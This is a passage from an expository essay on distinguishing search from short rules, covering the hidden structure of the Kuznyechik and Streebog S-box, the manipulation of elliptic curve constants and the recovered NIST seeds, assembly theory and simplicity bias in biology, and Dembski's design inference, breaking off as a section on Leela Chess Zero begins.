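Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian (2019), in *Anomalies and Vector Space Search*, put such measurements on one scale. An S-box has an anomaly of *a* for some property if about one random S-box in 2^*a* does at least as well. This equals Yudkowsky's optimization bits when the baseline treats all permutations as equally likely. Skipjack's linear anomaly is 54.4. The same idea applies to program length, and Perrin puts the "Kolmogorov anomaly" of π at 528 or more for programs in C. The table compares five S-boxes, including those of MD2, an old hash function, and Kalyna, a Ukrainian cipher.

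| S-box | How its designers made it | Differential anomaly | Linear anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD2 | Random shuffle | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Skipjack | Not disclosed | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Kuznyechik and Streebog | Disputed | 80.6 | 34.4 |
| Kalyna | Guided search | 104.2 | 235.8 |
| AES | Inversion in a finite field | 7,382.1 | 3,329.4 |

A large anomaly shows that a table is not a random draw, but not whether it came from search or a short rule. Kalyna's designers searched and AES's designers used a formula, yet both tables score far above chance. A small anomaly doesn't prove that a table is random either, since the shuffle behind MD2's table came from the digits of pi, which a short program can print.

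The figures for AES also show a flaw in the method, because no true anomaly can exceed 1,684. AES's own table is one of the 2^1684 permutations, so a random permutation has at least a 2^-1684 chance of doing as well. The impossible values come from treating the deviations as independent, which is badly wrong for extreme tables. The error is probably much smaller for a table like Skipjack's, which is closer to the ordinary range, but 54.4 is still an estimate, not an exact probability. The bound of 2^-1059 does not have this problem because it comes from counting alone.

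### Could filtering many random tables explain it?

The designers never claimed that π was the first table they drew. They said that they drew many and kept a good one, which raises the chance of ending up with something unusual. Suppose that a fraction p of all permutations has some property. Someone draws N permutations independently and keeps one of them, by any criterion at all. The chosen table can have the property only if at least one of the N has it, and the chance of that is no greater than the N separate chances added together:

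P(the chosen table has the property) ≤ N × p

So N independent draws raise the chance at most N-fold. This limit holds even for a criterion that secretly favours structured tables, because it can only pick from the tables drawn.

A million computers, each testing a billion tables a second, would need about 38 years to test N = 2^80 tables. The chance of finding one with a 624-bit program would still be below 2^-979, and the chance of finding a TKlog would be below about 2^-1521.

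The differential anomaly of π is 80.6, so someone filtering random tables would have needed roughly 2^80 draws to match π's resistance to differential attack. If that estimate is anywhere near right, independent draws cannot explain the table's resistance, let alone its structure.

The limit does not apply to a guided search, in which each candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. For example, drawing 100-bit strings at random takes about 2^100 draws to produce the string of all ones, but flipping one randomly chosen bit at a time, and keeping the flip only if it adds a one, takes about 450 flips on average. Similarly, a search that swaps table entries can reach a table as good as Skipjack's without testing 2^54 tables.

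A guided search would still need something to lead it to a TKlog. Kuznyechik's designers suggested that optimising an S-box against differential and linear attack produces such structure, which Perrin calls "simply not true". Kalyna's table supports Perrin, because its designers used a guided search and beat π on both measures. A search with these criteria therefore need not end at a TKlog and could find better tables.

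Perrin also tested the possibility that the designers chose the rule first. In a sample of a million random TKlogs, none had a better worst case than π for either differential or linear attack. About one in 1,550 was at least as good as π on both anomalies. Among the TKlogs that share its worst-case values, π is typical. The results are what one would expect if the designers had chosen the TKlog rule, found the best worst-case values it allows, and picked at random among the tables that reach them.

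On this account, π comes from a short rule whose constants someone chose with a small search, perhaps over a few thousand settings. That is the best-supported history of the table, though Perrin could think of no good reason for it. Two simpler logarithms do better than π on both anomalies. The table doesn't show whether the designers tried other rules first. Cryptographers have argued about this kind of hidden choice in elliptic curves.

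### The designers' replies

At the ISO meeting in April 2019, Shishkin said the designers had not known of the structure and would have changed the table if they had. They believed some partition of this kind can be found in almost any S-box. Delegates from several countries asked for an explanation. Tomer Ashur of the Belgian delegation had reservations about Perrin's probability and thought the true figure might be higher.

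Running the original search again would settle the matter. In *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, a page of questions and answers, Perrin recounts meeting the reputed designer in Paris that October. The designer maintained that the table was random and said that the program was lost. A program from 2007 could easily go missing, and without it nobody can check his story, but the loss does not make the coincidence any likelier.

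Another reply was that structured S-boxes are common. The Russian side counted about 2^1488 tables that can be built by known methods, and argued that this number was approaching the total of 2^1684. But it is 2^196 times smaller than the total. Even if the count is right, the probability that 2^80 independent draws would produce any of these tables is at most 2^-116.

The designers also pointed out that the S-box of AES has a structure. However, the AES designers announced that structure and never claimed to have drawn the table at random. BelT is a closer comparison, since its table comes from exponentiation in the same kind of field. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, Agievich (2019), one of BelT's designers, explains that the team announced this in 2002. They accepted somewhat weaker resistance to linear and differential attack than inversion gives,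 to avoid the simple quadratic equations that inversion leaves between inputs and outputs. Readers therefore don't have to infer how BelT's table was made, and its code is public.

The most substantial objection, which Perrin attributes to the designers, is that a short program in C tells us something about C but nothing about π. Perrin dismissed this as "not even wrong", but the choice of programming language does matter for a string of only 1,684 bits.

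The gap is too large for the objection to hold here. C and the machine code of PC processors are both older than the table, so nobody designed them around it, and the processors have no instruction for taking logarithms in a finite field. The code golfers tried many languages, and picking the best of a thousand afterwards calls for a penalty of only 10 bits, which would change 2^-1059 to 2^-1049. For the claim of a random draw to hold, an ordinary processor's instruction set would have to make this one table about a thousand bits shorter to describe, purely by accident.

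Bonnetain and colleagues call several of the designers' claims "factually incorrect", and the claim that the table was drawn at random is no longer plausible. The probabilities do not show who knew about the structure or why anyone would want it. Perrin allows that someone else may have tampered with the generation process, in which case Shishkin's colleagues could have been sincere.

### Attacks and standards

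The suspicion of a backdoor comes from work by Arnaud Bannier, who showed that one type of deliberately weakened cipher needs an S-box that maps a simple partition of its inputs to a simple partition of its outputs. Both of Bannier's partitions consist of sets shifted by addition. In π, the input sets come from multiplication and only the output sets come from addition, so the known method of building a backdoor doesn't apply directly. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, Perrin (2019) told an internet research group on cryptography that the structure required a new security analysis but that no attack using it was known.

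Perrin was more worried about Streebog than about Kuznyechik. Streebog's mixing step turned out to be a multiplication in the same version of the field that the TKlog uses, so the two parts could interact. Kuznyechik's mixing step uses a different version.

Fomin (2023), in *On the Impossibility of an Invariant Attack on Kuznyechik*, later studied attacks that look for a set of internal states which the cipher maps back onto itself, for suitable keys, after one or more rounds. The first decomposition reveals sets that π by itself maps neatly onto others, but Fomin proved that the mixing step always breaks them up, so no attack of this kind can exploit the structure. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of attack, and it doesn't apply to Streebog.

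ISO adopted Streebog in October 2018, before Perrin published the TKlog. In April 2019, ISO's working group postponed Kuznyechik for a six-month study and asked for known attacks and the probability of a TKlog. By January 2020, Perrin's summary listed Streebog as still in good standing at ISO, but not Kuznyechik. Both remained Russian standards and have entries in the series of documents that describes internet protocols, but the entry for Kuznyechik, *GOST R 34.12-2015* (Dolmatov, 2016), is marked as informational, not as an internet standard.

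## Elliptic curve constants: a search hidden behind a simple procedure

Kuznyechik's designers said they had searched at random, but outsiders found a short rule. With elliptic curves, by contrast, a standards body publishes a short rule for choosing a constant, and critics suspect that someone searched for a rule that gives the constant they wanted.

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

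y² = x³ + ax + b

where x and y are whole numbers and only remainders after division by a large prime p count. Points on the curve can be added together. Multiplying a public point by a secret number is quick, but on a good curve nobody knows how to recover the secret number in a reasonable time. On some curves it is easy, and standards exclude the known weak kinds. Someone who had secretly discovered another weakness could propose a curve that has it, and the usual checks would not detect the problem.

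### Hashing a seed

Some standards, including a Chinese one from 2010 and a French one from 2011, list only the constants of a curve. In 2000 the American standards agency, NIST, published five curves, including P-256, and gave a 160-bit seed for each. All five have a = −3. Anyone can hash a curve's seed with SHA-1, turn the result into a number c, and check that b²c = −27 modulo p. Nobody knows how to run the hash backwards, so a designer with one particular weak curve in mind could not find a seed that leads to it.

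A designer can still try one seed after another, as the cryptographer Michael Scott pointed out in 1999. If one curve in a million had a secret weakness, the designer would need only about a million acceptable curves to find one. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed in *How to manipulate curve standards* how little computing such an attack takes. In place of a weakness, they used the harmless string BADA55, six hexadecimal digits that read as "bad-ass". SafeCurves' *BADA55 elliptic curves* explains that the team chose the string in advance and does not regard it as a weakness.

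For the first family of curves, the team varied the seed until b began with BADA55EC. Eight hexadecimal digits match by chance with probability 2^-32. The curves also had to pass strict public security tests, and only about one curve in 2^15 passes, so each success needed roughly 2^47 seeds. The team used 41 graphics cards, each of which could hash 170 million seeds a second. At that rate 2^47 seeds take just under six hours, and the team found its 256-bit curve within seven hours. It produced three such curves in about two days.

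The BADA55 Research Team also replaced SHA-1 with Keccak, the winner of a public competition for a new hash function. The change made the search faster, though it looks like extra caution. The team objects to the standard term "verifiably random" for curves of this kind, because users who verify the hash still can't verify that anyone chose the seed at random.

### Brainpool's published rule

Scott had suggested taking b from the digits of pi, since everyone would accept that nobody had rigged them. In 2005 Brainpool, a German consortium, complained that NIST's seeds were unexplained and derived its own from pi and e, the base of natural logarithms. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". Brainpool's procedure hashes the seed, tests the resulting curve, and increments the seed until a curve passes.

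Anyone could have checked this rule by running it, but the BADA55 Research Team (2015) found that the published procedure generates only the largest of Brainpool's seven standard sizes, the 512-bit curve. The other six come from a slightly different procedure, which appeared a few years later in a separate document that didn't mention the discrepancy. When the number b fails one of the tests, the first procedure goes back to look for a new a, while the second keeps a and tries another b.

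The curves also had a visible flaw. In the 256-bit curve, the last 24 hexadecimal digits of a are the same as the first 24 digits of b. Two random numbers match in this way with probability 2^-96. These matched because the procedure built each constant from several hashes and fed the same input to the hash function twice. Johannes Merkle, who co-wrote the later document, admitted that the overlap was "unfortunate". Neither problem suggests sabotage. But a published rule is evidence only if someone runs it, and apparently nobody had for years.

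### Varying the procedure

For their second family, Bernstein and colleagues offered an "improved" version of Brainpool's method. It starts from cos(1), which they justified by noting that Brainpool had already used e and pi, and an older hash function had used sin(1). The seed for a is a 32-bit counter followed by the digits of cos(1). The seed for b flips every bit of that seed, which rules out Brainpool's overlap. SHA3-512, a modern hash function, turns the two seeds into a and b, and the counter goes up by one until a curve passes every test, which first happens at 184.

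The 128 hexadecimal digits of its a include BADA55. The string could start at 123 places, so the probability of it appearing by chance is 123/2^24, or about 2^-17. The team had run about 2^20 procedures of this kind, which took a few hours on its cluster, and published one that gave the string. Nobody had tampered with cos(1), the hash or the counter.

The 2014 version of the paper lists the options. None of them is strange on its own.

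| Choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value: 17 constants and their reciprocals, scaled in up to three ways | 73 | 6.2 |
| Hash function | 10 | 3.3 |
| Length of the seed | 6 | 2.6 |
| Order of the bytes | 2 | 1.0 |
| Size of the counter | 5 | 2.3 |
| Counter before or after the constant | 2 | 1.0 |
| Rounding or truncating the constant | 2 | 1.0 |
| How the seeds for a and b are related | 8 | 3.0 |

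Multiplying the options gives 1,401,600 combinations, or 20.4 bits, though some of them coincide. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the nicest of several successes, one with a low counter. The low counter is weak evidence of a search, because a procedure of this kind typically has to try about 2^15 counters before a curve passes, and it finishes by counter 184 less than 1% of the time.

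Merkle objected that pi and e are by far the most prominent constants, while cos(1) was "quite arbitrarily chosen". The BADA55 Research Team's *New VPR curves* (2015) presents another curve in response, whose seed comes from e and whose coefficient *a* also contains BADA55.

Merkle's objection was fair, but it removes only one set of choices. In the 2014 list, e accounts for three of the 73 starting values. Keeping only those three leaves about 58,000 combinations, or nearly 16 bits. Trying that many procedures gives about a one in three chance of finding a string of probability 2^-17. Adding another two or three yes-or-no choices would make success likely again.

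The replacement curve is also evidence that the team searched for the string deliberately. Even if they had generated a few curves, noticed an amusing string in one and pretended to have aimed for it, finding the same string in another curve would still have taken a large search.

### Charging for the choice of rule

Suppose an observer would have accepted any of M procedures, and a designer privately runs them all. If each resulting curve has some property with probability ε, the chance that at least one has it is at most Mε, the same limit as for filtering random cipher tables. For independent curves, *Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) gives the exact chance as 1 − (1 − ε)^M. When ε = 1/M, this chance is about 63%, so it is not surprising that the designer can present a curve with that property.

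In bits, a property of probability ε seems to require a coincidence of log2(1/ε) bits. The designer's freedom supplies log2 M of them, so what remains is

log2(1/ε) − log2 M

For the BADA55 curves made by varying the procedure, ε is 2^-17 and M is 2^20. About eight of the procedures should produce the string, and the chance that none does is about one in 3,000. The remaining coincidence is 17 − 20 = −3 bits, so the apparent simplicity of the rule offers no protection. If a weakness occurred in one curve in 2^40, the same number of procedures would leave 20 bits of protection, because the chance that at least one of them produces a weak curve is about one in a million.

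The charge fits the earlier method of comparing explanations by their total length. If a million other rules would have looked just as obvious, identifying the one the designer used takes 20 bits, even though a rule made of obvious steps seems to need no bits beyond those that describe the steps. A designer can use 17 of the 20 bits to select a curve with a hidden property.

The relevant number is how many procedures the public would have accepted, which is hard to estimate. Bernstein and colleagues report that people shown a single procedure usually see only a few ways to vary it and cannot conceive of 2^20 variations, although 20 independent yes-or-no choices are enough to produce that many. Also varying the prime and the form of the equation would raise the number above 2^30.

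A search is also hard to detect without knowing its criterion. Anyone told in advance to look for BADA55 would take the string as strong evidence of a search, since an honestly chosen procedure produces it only once in about 2^17 cases. With a real secret weakness, only the designer would know what to look for, and everyone else would see an ordinary curve generated by a simple rule.

### Where the NIST seeds came from

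The NSA supplied the seeds for NIST's curves without explaining them. Suspicion grew partly because the agency had put a backdoor in a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The BADA55 curves show that the NSA had an opportunity to choose weak curves, but not that it did so. Bernstein and colleagues say they make no claim about whether anyone has carried out such an attack.

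For years the best account of the seeds was a story about Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced them in 1997. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* reports that Solinas told a colleague he had hashed a sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise." His computer was later replaced, and he forgot the exact words. He tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none matched. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes another recollection, in which the message also asked for a raise for Bob Reiter, who wrote the code.

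Solinas died in early 2023. That year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, and several backers offered $12,288 to anyone who recovered the phrases, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity. Even a recovered phrase would not have ruled out a search, because someone could have tried many wordings until one gave a suitable curve.

In October 2026, a team at Anthropic claimed the full bounty after one of the company's Claude models worked out that the seeds came from a random-number generator, not from a phrase. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the method, which Valsorda confirmed by writing his own version. Someone started drand48, a standard random-number generator, with the current time in seconds. A program then took 20 bytes at a time from its output as a seed until one gave a valid curve. The seed for P-256 is number 1,842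 in a run that began on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34, Greenwich time.

Coincidence cannot explain the match. The method reproduces ten published seeds, totaling 1,600 bits, five for NIST's curves and five for examples in an earlier standard. The seeds come from six runs. Identifying each run means specifying one second within a two-year period, which takes 26 bits, and specifying each seed's position in its run takes about 13. Describing all ten seeds this way takes 6 × 26 + 10 × 13 = 286 bits, more than 1,300 fewer than the seeds contain. The generator was already a standard library function, so describing it adds few bits compared with that difference.

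The short rule still leaves some freedom, because someone could have tried many starting times. Valsorda allows for any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 valid curves in a run, which gives about 2^30 possible curves, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves using 70 bits of freedom, and the discovery rules that out.

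Valsorda concludes that 30 bits are too few to target any small class of weak curves. But they would be enough to target the one-in-a-million weakness that Scott imagined, since about a thousand of the 2^30 curves would have it. The case against such a weakness rests on an older argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that some other researcher would probably have found so large a class of weak curves in more than 25 years. Valsorda adds that the weakness would have been a poor backdoor, because anyone else who discovered it could have used it.

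The six runs produced 21 valid seeds, but the standards include only ten of them, and nobody knows why the program skipped the rest. Valsorda suggests a bug, since the calculations were still difficult in 1997. A filter that passes about half the curves is also far too weak to single out a rare kind. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) lists other gaps, including one seed for a curve of a different type and most of the public starting points on the curves.

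### Leaving less to choose

One remedy is to restrict the choices until hardly any alternatives remain. In 2014 a group including Microsoft researchers proposed curves with the smallest constant that passes every test, a rule that needs no hash or seed. But which constant is smallest depends on the prime, the form of the equation and the list of tests. Bernstein and colleagues counted 294,912 defensible combinations, or about 18 bits.

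They found less freedom in a demand for the fastest curve that meets stated security requirements. Their example is Curve25519:

y² = x³ + 486662x² + x, modulo 2^255 − 19

A rival to Curve25519 has to beat it in public speed tests on many kinds of processor. The team estimates that at most 960 curves could be presented as the fastest under some set of security requirements. That gives a designer about 10 bits of freedom, so a search through those curves would find one with a property of probability 2^-17 less than 1% of the time. Bernstein, who is on the team, designed Curve25519 and has an interest in the comparison, but others can check the count. The team knows of no proposal that leaves only one possible curve.

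Neves (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, argued that even fully rigid curves are open to manipulation. A designer who dislikes the result can add a security test or make a different efficiency argument, and either will sound sensible. Neves therefore wanted the procedure fixed in advance, preferably by people other than the curve's designers. This works only if nobody has already run the procedure, because whoever drafts it can test many versions in private and propose the one that gives the desired result.

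Public randomness would prevent this hidden search. If the rules are published first and the seed comes from a later event that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw, the designer cannot know the curve in advance. The organisers would also have to commit to a single draw, because discarding unwelcome results would be another way to search.

A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Million Dollar Curve* objected that a draw can't select everything. Fast arithmetic needs a carefully chosen prime and a suitable form of equation, so designers would still choose both, and a draw wouldn't prevent a secret weakness in either. A fair draw also does little against a common weakness. If one acceptable curve in a hundred is weak, the draw has a 1% chance of picking a weak one.

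## Molecules and organisms: selection or biased generation

Unlike a cipher, a living thing has no designer whom outsiders could ask about its origin. Natural selection does not meet the strict definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, because no part of the population stores a criterion, but it works much as a search does. Mutation produces many variants, and those that do best by a single standard, the number of surviving offspring, become common.

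If such a search leaves a recognisable mark on its products, scientists could use a spacecraft to look for life without knowing anything about alien biochemistry. The chemist Leroy Cronin, the astrobiologist Sara Walker and their colleagues have proposed such a mark in assembly theory, which they have developed since 2017. According to the theory, any molecule that is both complicated and present in many identical copies must be a product of selection.

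### Joins and copies

Assembly theory measures how complicated an object is by its assembly index, the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts when any block already built can be reused. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, 2025) compares two strings with the same six letters. The string zbzbzc takes four joins, because z and b make zb, two copies of zb make zbzb, and z and c are then added one at a time. The string zzzbbc has no block worth reusing, so it takes five joins, the most that any six-letter string can need. A string of a hundred ones takes only eight joins, for example by building runs of 2, 3, 6, 12, 24, 25, 50 and 100.

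For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. *Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence of Life* (Walker, 2026) gives an index of 7 for asparagine and 12 for tryptophan, both amino acids, and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells.

The index falls when an object contains repeated blocks, but no other kind of pattern lowers it. Kempes and colleagues imagine a chain molecule whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can compute the digits, but the chain's index is about as high as a random chain's. They consider this correct for chemistry before life, because no computer existed to run the program and each unit had to join the chain separately. The argument is sound for a pool of simple chemicals. It also means the index depends on an assumption about which short rules lifeless matter can carry out.

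A single complicated molecule proves little. A messy reaction can produce countless complicated molecules, each almost unique, just as any 100 coin tosses produce an improbable record. A second record identical to the first would be another matter, because independent tosses repeat a given record with probability 2^-100. The assembly equation therefore combines the index with the number of copies:

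A = the sum over kinds of object i of e^(a_i) × (n_i − 1) / N

Here a_i is the assembly index of kind i, n_i is its number of copies, and N is the total number of objects in the sample. A kind with only one copy adds nothing to A. In a sample of a million molecules, 101 copies of a molecule with index 15 add about 327 to A, while 101 copies of one with index 5 add about 0.015.

Kempes and colleagues conjecture that A measures the total amount of selection behind a sample. But the equation for A contains no baseline probability, so A does not measure how unlikely the sample would be without selection. Copies alone are also weak evidence of a search, since a photocopier can make a million copies of one record of coin tosses without comparing it with any other record.

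### The proposed threshold for life

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, used simulations to estimate a baseline probability of forming a particular molecule. They modeled a molecule's formation as a random walk through a branching tree of possible joins and generated three million such trees. The number of choices grew with each step, and the rates of competing reactions varied ten-thousandfold. At an assembly index between 15 and 20, the probability fell to about one in 10^23, or roughly one molecule per mole of substance, which is far too little for any instrument to detect.

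A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule apart and weighs the pieces, so a molecule with many different parts should produce many distinct peaks. For more than 100 small molecules and peptides (short chains of amino acids), the number of peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index. Counting peaks in the laboratory therefore gives an estimate of the index even for a molecule of unknown structure.

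In the main test, Marshall and colleagues analysed mixtures, aiming to fragment the 15 strongest signals from each one, mostly within a single mass range. The samples from living things included bacteria, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. The lifeless samples included extracts of quartz and granite, sugar-forming reactions, and mixtures made with electric sparks to imitate the early Earth. The team also analysed coal, burnt yeast and several samples whose origin was unknown at the time, including a meteorite and biological material about 14 million years old. Only material made by living things gave an index above about 15. Bay sediment and some of the whisky scored below that, so a low reading does not rule out life.

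The simulation had already given a similar value, so the threshold is less arbitrary than one chosen after the measurements. But the lifeless samples cover little of the chemistry that can occur on a planet. Even if thirty varied lifeless mixtures all stayed below 15, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly one in ten, at 95% confidence.

*Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes a more demanding test, in which chemists start from one-carbon ingredients in a single vessel and try to make detectable amounts of high-index molecules without life. It gives tryptophan, one of the most complicated molecules known to form without life, an index of 14, while Walker gives it 12, and this two-step difference matters because the threshold is 15.

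A reading above the threshold would not mean that the organism itself had searched. Yew trees make Taxol, a cancer drug with an index of about 30, through a fixed series of reactions, without comparing alternatives. Their genes store the results of a search over many earlier generations.

### Is the index just compression?

A group around the computer scientist Hector Zenil argues that the assembly index renames an existing idea. When a file compressor meets a repeated passage, it stores a reference to the earlier copy, much as an assembly pathway reuses a finished block. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) equate the index of a string with the size of the smallest set of substitution rules that generates it. They place the index in the Lempel-Ziv family of compressors, which includes the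 method used in ZIP files, and treat it as another computable approximation to Kolmogorov complexity.

Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant by Naive Statistical Algorithms*, add that ordinary compression algorithms separate organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as assembly theory does on the same data. They say the separation is due to molecular length alone.

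Kempes and colleagues reply with examples in which the index and the compressors disagree. Huffman coding gives frequent letters shorter codes, so the length of its output depends only on how often each letter occurs. It encodes both zbzbzc and zzzbbc in nine bits, although their indices differ. Lempel-Ziv-Welch (LZW), another compressor, needs about 45 steps to encode a run of 1,024 identical letters, which can be built in only ten joins. In 10,000 random rearrangements of one 16-letter string, the correlation between the index and the LZW length was only 0.25.

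They also prove that computing the index of a string is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems with no known fast solution. Huffman coding and LZW are fast, so neither can give the exact index of every string unless every problem in that class has a fast solution.

These results refute the claim that the index is identical to those compressors. They do not show that it is something other than compression, and Kempes and colleagues concede that it "might be considered an optimal compression strategy". Optimal versions of some compression schemes are NP-complete too. Ozelim and colleagues, answering an earlier version of the reply, maintain that the index and LZW converge as strings get longer, but this is weak evidence about a molecule with 30 bonds.

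A better argument for the index is that it doesn't depend on how a chemist writes the molecule down. Two standard notations for the same molecule can compress to different lengths, but the index stays the same as long as everyone uses bonds as the building blocks and counts the joins in the same way.

The disagreement matters for detecting selection only if one measure separates living from lifeless samples better than the other, and molecular size might separate them as well as either. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, calculated the assembly index for 99 million molecules. On logarithmic scales, the number of bonds accounts for 72% of the index's variation. Marshall and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing molecules of similar mass, but a fair comparison would run the index and the compressors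 on the same samples with size held constant. Rutter and colleagues still use a threshold of about 15. They have trained software to estimate the index from the simpler spectra that missions to Titan and Europa would collect.

### Complicated minerals

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for lifeless objects above the threshold of 15. They chose clusters of oxygen and other atoms that are thought to form in water before becoming part of a crystal. Repetition keeps the index of these clusters low. Two silicon-oxygen bonds that share their silicon atom make SiO2, and joining two of these makes SiO4, so four bonds need only two joins. A cluster in the mineral tourmaline has more than 100 bonds but an index of only 11, or 14 by the looser counting method on which the threshold is based.

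By that looser method, the most complicated clusters have an index of 20 in the mineral ewingite and 21 in ilmajokite. By the stricter method, both have an index of 18, which is still above 15.

Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) replied in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* that the threshold applies only to measured values for organic molecules with covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons). Hazen's team had calculated its values from crystal structures. Walker and colleagues argue that, in solution, such clusters pair with other ions in so many ways that nobody could count identical copies. They also expect objects made from different building blocks to have a different threshold.

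*Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices'* (Hazen, Burns and colleagues, 2024) points out that crystals up to a millimetre across imply at least a billion copies of the cluster in the surrounding water. The bonds are also largely covalent. The paper accepts that inorganic molecules may need their own threshold, and suggests that those formed without life have assembly indices below about 25.

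Nobody has yet measured these clusters with a spectrometer, so they don't refute the threshold for organic molecules. They do refute the broader idea that an index of 15 marks life in any chemistry. A probe sampling an unfamiliar chemistry would need lifeless samples of the same kind to find the threshold, and it might be unable to tell which samples were lifeless. The clusters' symmetry also suggests how they can be elaborate without a search. The same bonding rules apply at each matching position, so a few rules can produce the whole structure repeatedly.

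Johannes Jaeger, an evolutionary biologist, makes a more general objection. In *Assembly Theory*, Jaeger (2024) accepts that the theory can detect a bias towards certain complicated objects, but argues that it cannot show that natural selection caused the bias. The bias could also arise because energy barriers favour one reaction over another, because matter organises itself, as in a hurricane or a candle flame, or because of accidents in small populations. A modeller may also have left out a relevant cause.

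Kempes and colleagues respond that nobody has seen such causes produce arbitrarily complex objects without life. They also use "selection" for any mechanism that makes some objects form instead of others, including a simple difference in reaction rates. By that definition, a short rule that makes the same molecule every time also counts as selection. The theory alone therefore cannot distinguish search from a short rule. Its link to natural selection rests on the observation that, in organic chemistry, only life and technology have so far crossed the threshold.

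### Symmetry that nobody selected

The opposite error is to credit selection with something that random variation produces often anyway. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input-output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, study fixed procedures that turn an input into an output, such as the folding of an RNA sequence into a shape. If the inputs are random, the probability of an output x obeys

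P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's Kolmogorov complexity, usually from a compressor. The constants a and b depend on the procedure but not on x.

The bound holds because a common output has a short description. A program that contains the procedure can run it on every input, count how often each output occurs, and give output x a code of about −log2 P(x) bits. A complex output has no short description, so it cannot be common. The argument works only if the procedure is simple, because a complicated procedure could have a complex output built into it. With a = 1 and b = 0, an output with a complexity of 30 bits occurs at most about once in a billion trials, while one of 10 bits can occur as often as about once in a thousand trials. The bound is an upper limit, and some simple outputs are also rare.

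*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) applies this to protein complexes, in which several protein molecules stick together. Six copies of one protein can close into a ring if a single pair of patches on its surface fits together. An irregular cluster of six needs at least five different fits. If each fit has one chance in a thousand of arising by mutation, the ring has the same chance, and the irregular cluster has at most one in 10^15.

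In the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, complexes of six units are symmetric far more often than they would be if every arrangement were equally likely. To see whether this requires selection for symmetry, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of square tiles whose genes determine which edges stick together. Fitness was highest for any shape made of 16 tiles. Only five of the 13,079,255 such shapes have all the symmetries of a square, yet the simulations strongly favoured symmetric shapes, with a bias similar to that in the protein archive. Selection rewarded only size, so the symmetry came from the way genes produce shapes.

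This changes the number of optimization bits. If all the shapes were equally likely beforehand, hitting one of the five most symmetric would count as about 21 bits. That number may fall by more than half if the baseline is how often random genes produce each shape.

Johnston and colleagues folded random RNA sequences on a computer, counted how often each shape appeared, and compared those frequencies with the ones in a database of natural RNA. Shapes that were common among the random sequences were also common in nature, and simple shapes dominated both sets. Natural RNA has functions in cells, so it has certainly been under selection, but the agreement suggests that selection acted mostly on shapes that mutation produced often. The agreement does not rule out an advantage for symmetry in particular molecules, because such an advantage would also make simple shapes more common.

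Simplicity bias and assembly theory are compatible. A simple object can be abundant without much explanation, but many copies of a complex one are evidence against random inputs to a simple procedure. The simplicity-bias bound also limits how often an object should appear without selection, which the assembly equation does not. Investigators can use the bound only if they know the procedure well enough to estimate the constants.

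### Inferring a designer by elimination

In *The Design Inference* (1998), William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, proposed a filter for recognising design. An investigator first asks whether a natural law makes the event likely, and then whether chance could plausibly have produced it. If the event is extremely improbable and fits a pattern that someone could have stated independently, the investigator infers design.

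Dembski's best-known example is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official whose supposedly random draws gave Democrats the top line of the ballot 40 times out of 41. Fair draws would favour Democrats at least that strongly in about one of every 52 billion runs of 41. Suspecting cheating is reasonable here because people already know that officials can have the motive and means to cheat.

The filter is much less reliable when the possible causes are unknown, because an investigator can exclude only the laws they have thought of. In *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, Elsberry and Shallit (2011) reply that simple computations tend to produce patterns with short descriptions. A compressible string therefore points to such a computation, which need not involve a designer. For example, a loop can print a thousand ones in a row, although the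 probability of a fair coin producing them is far below Dembski's limit of about 2^-500.

The step that excludes chance is also unreliable if it treats an organism as the result of a single draw. Natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, so it can reach results that independent draws would almost never produce, as other guided searches can. An object could therefore pass every stage of the filter and still have come from a search that nobody designed.

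## Leela Chess Zero: does one pass through the network look ahead?

Researchers can rerun a neural network as often as they like and read every number it computes, whereas nobody has a full record of the variants that evolution rejected. Chess networks are useful for telling search from a short rule because computers have traditionally found strong moves by search. A typical position has roughly 30 legal moves, so a move, a reply and a second move can lead to some 27,000 positions. A chess program, or engine, explores part of this tree of possible moves, scores the positions it reaches and works back to the best first move.

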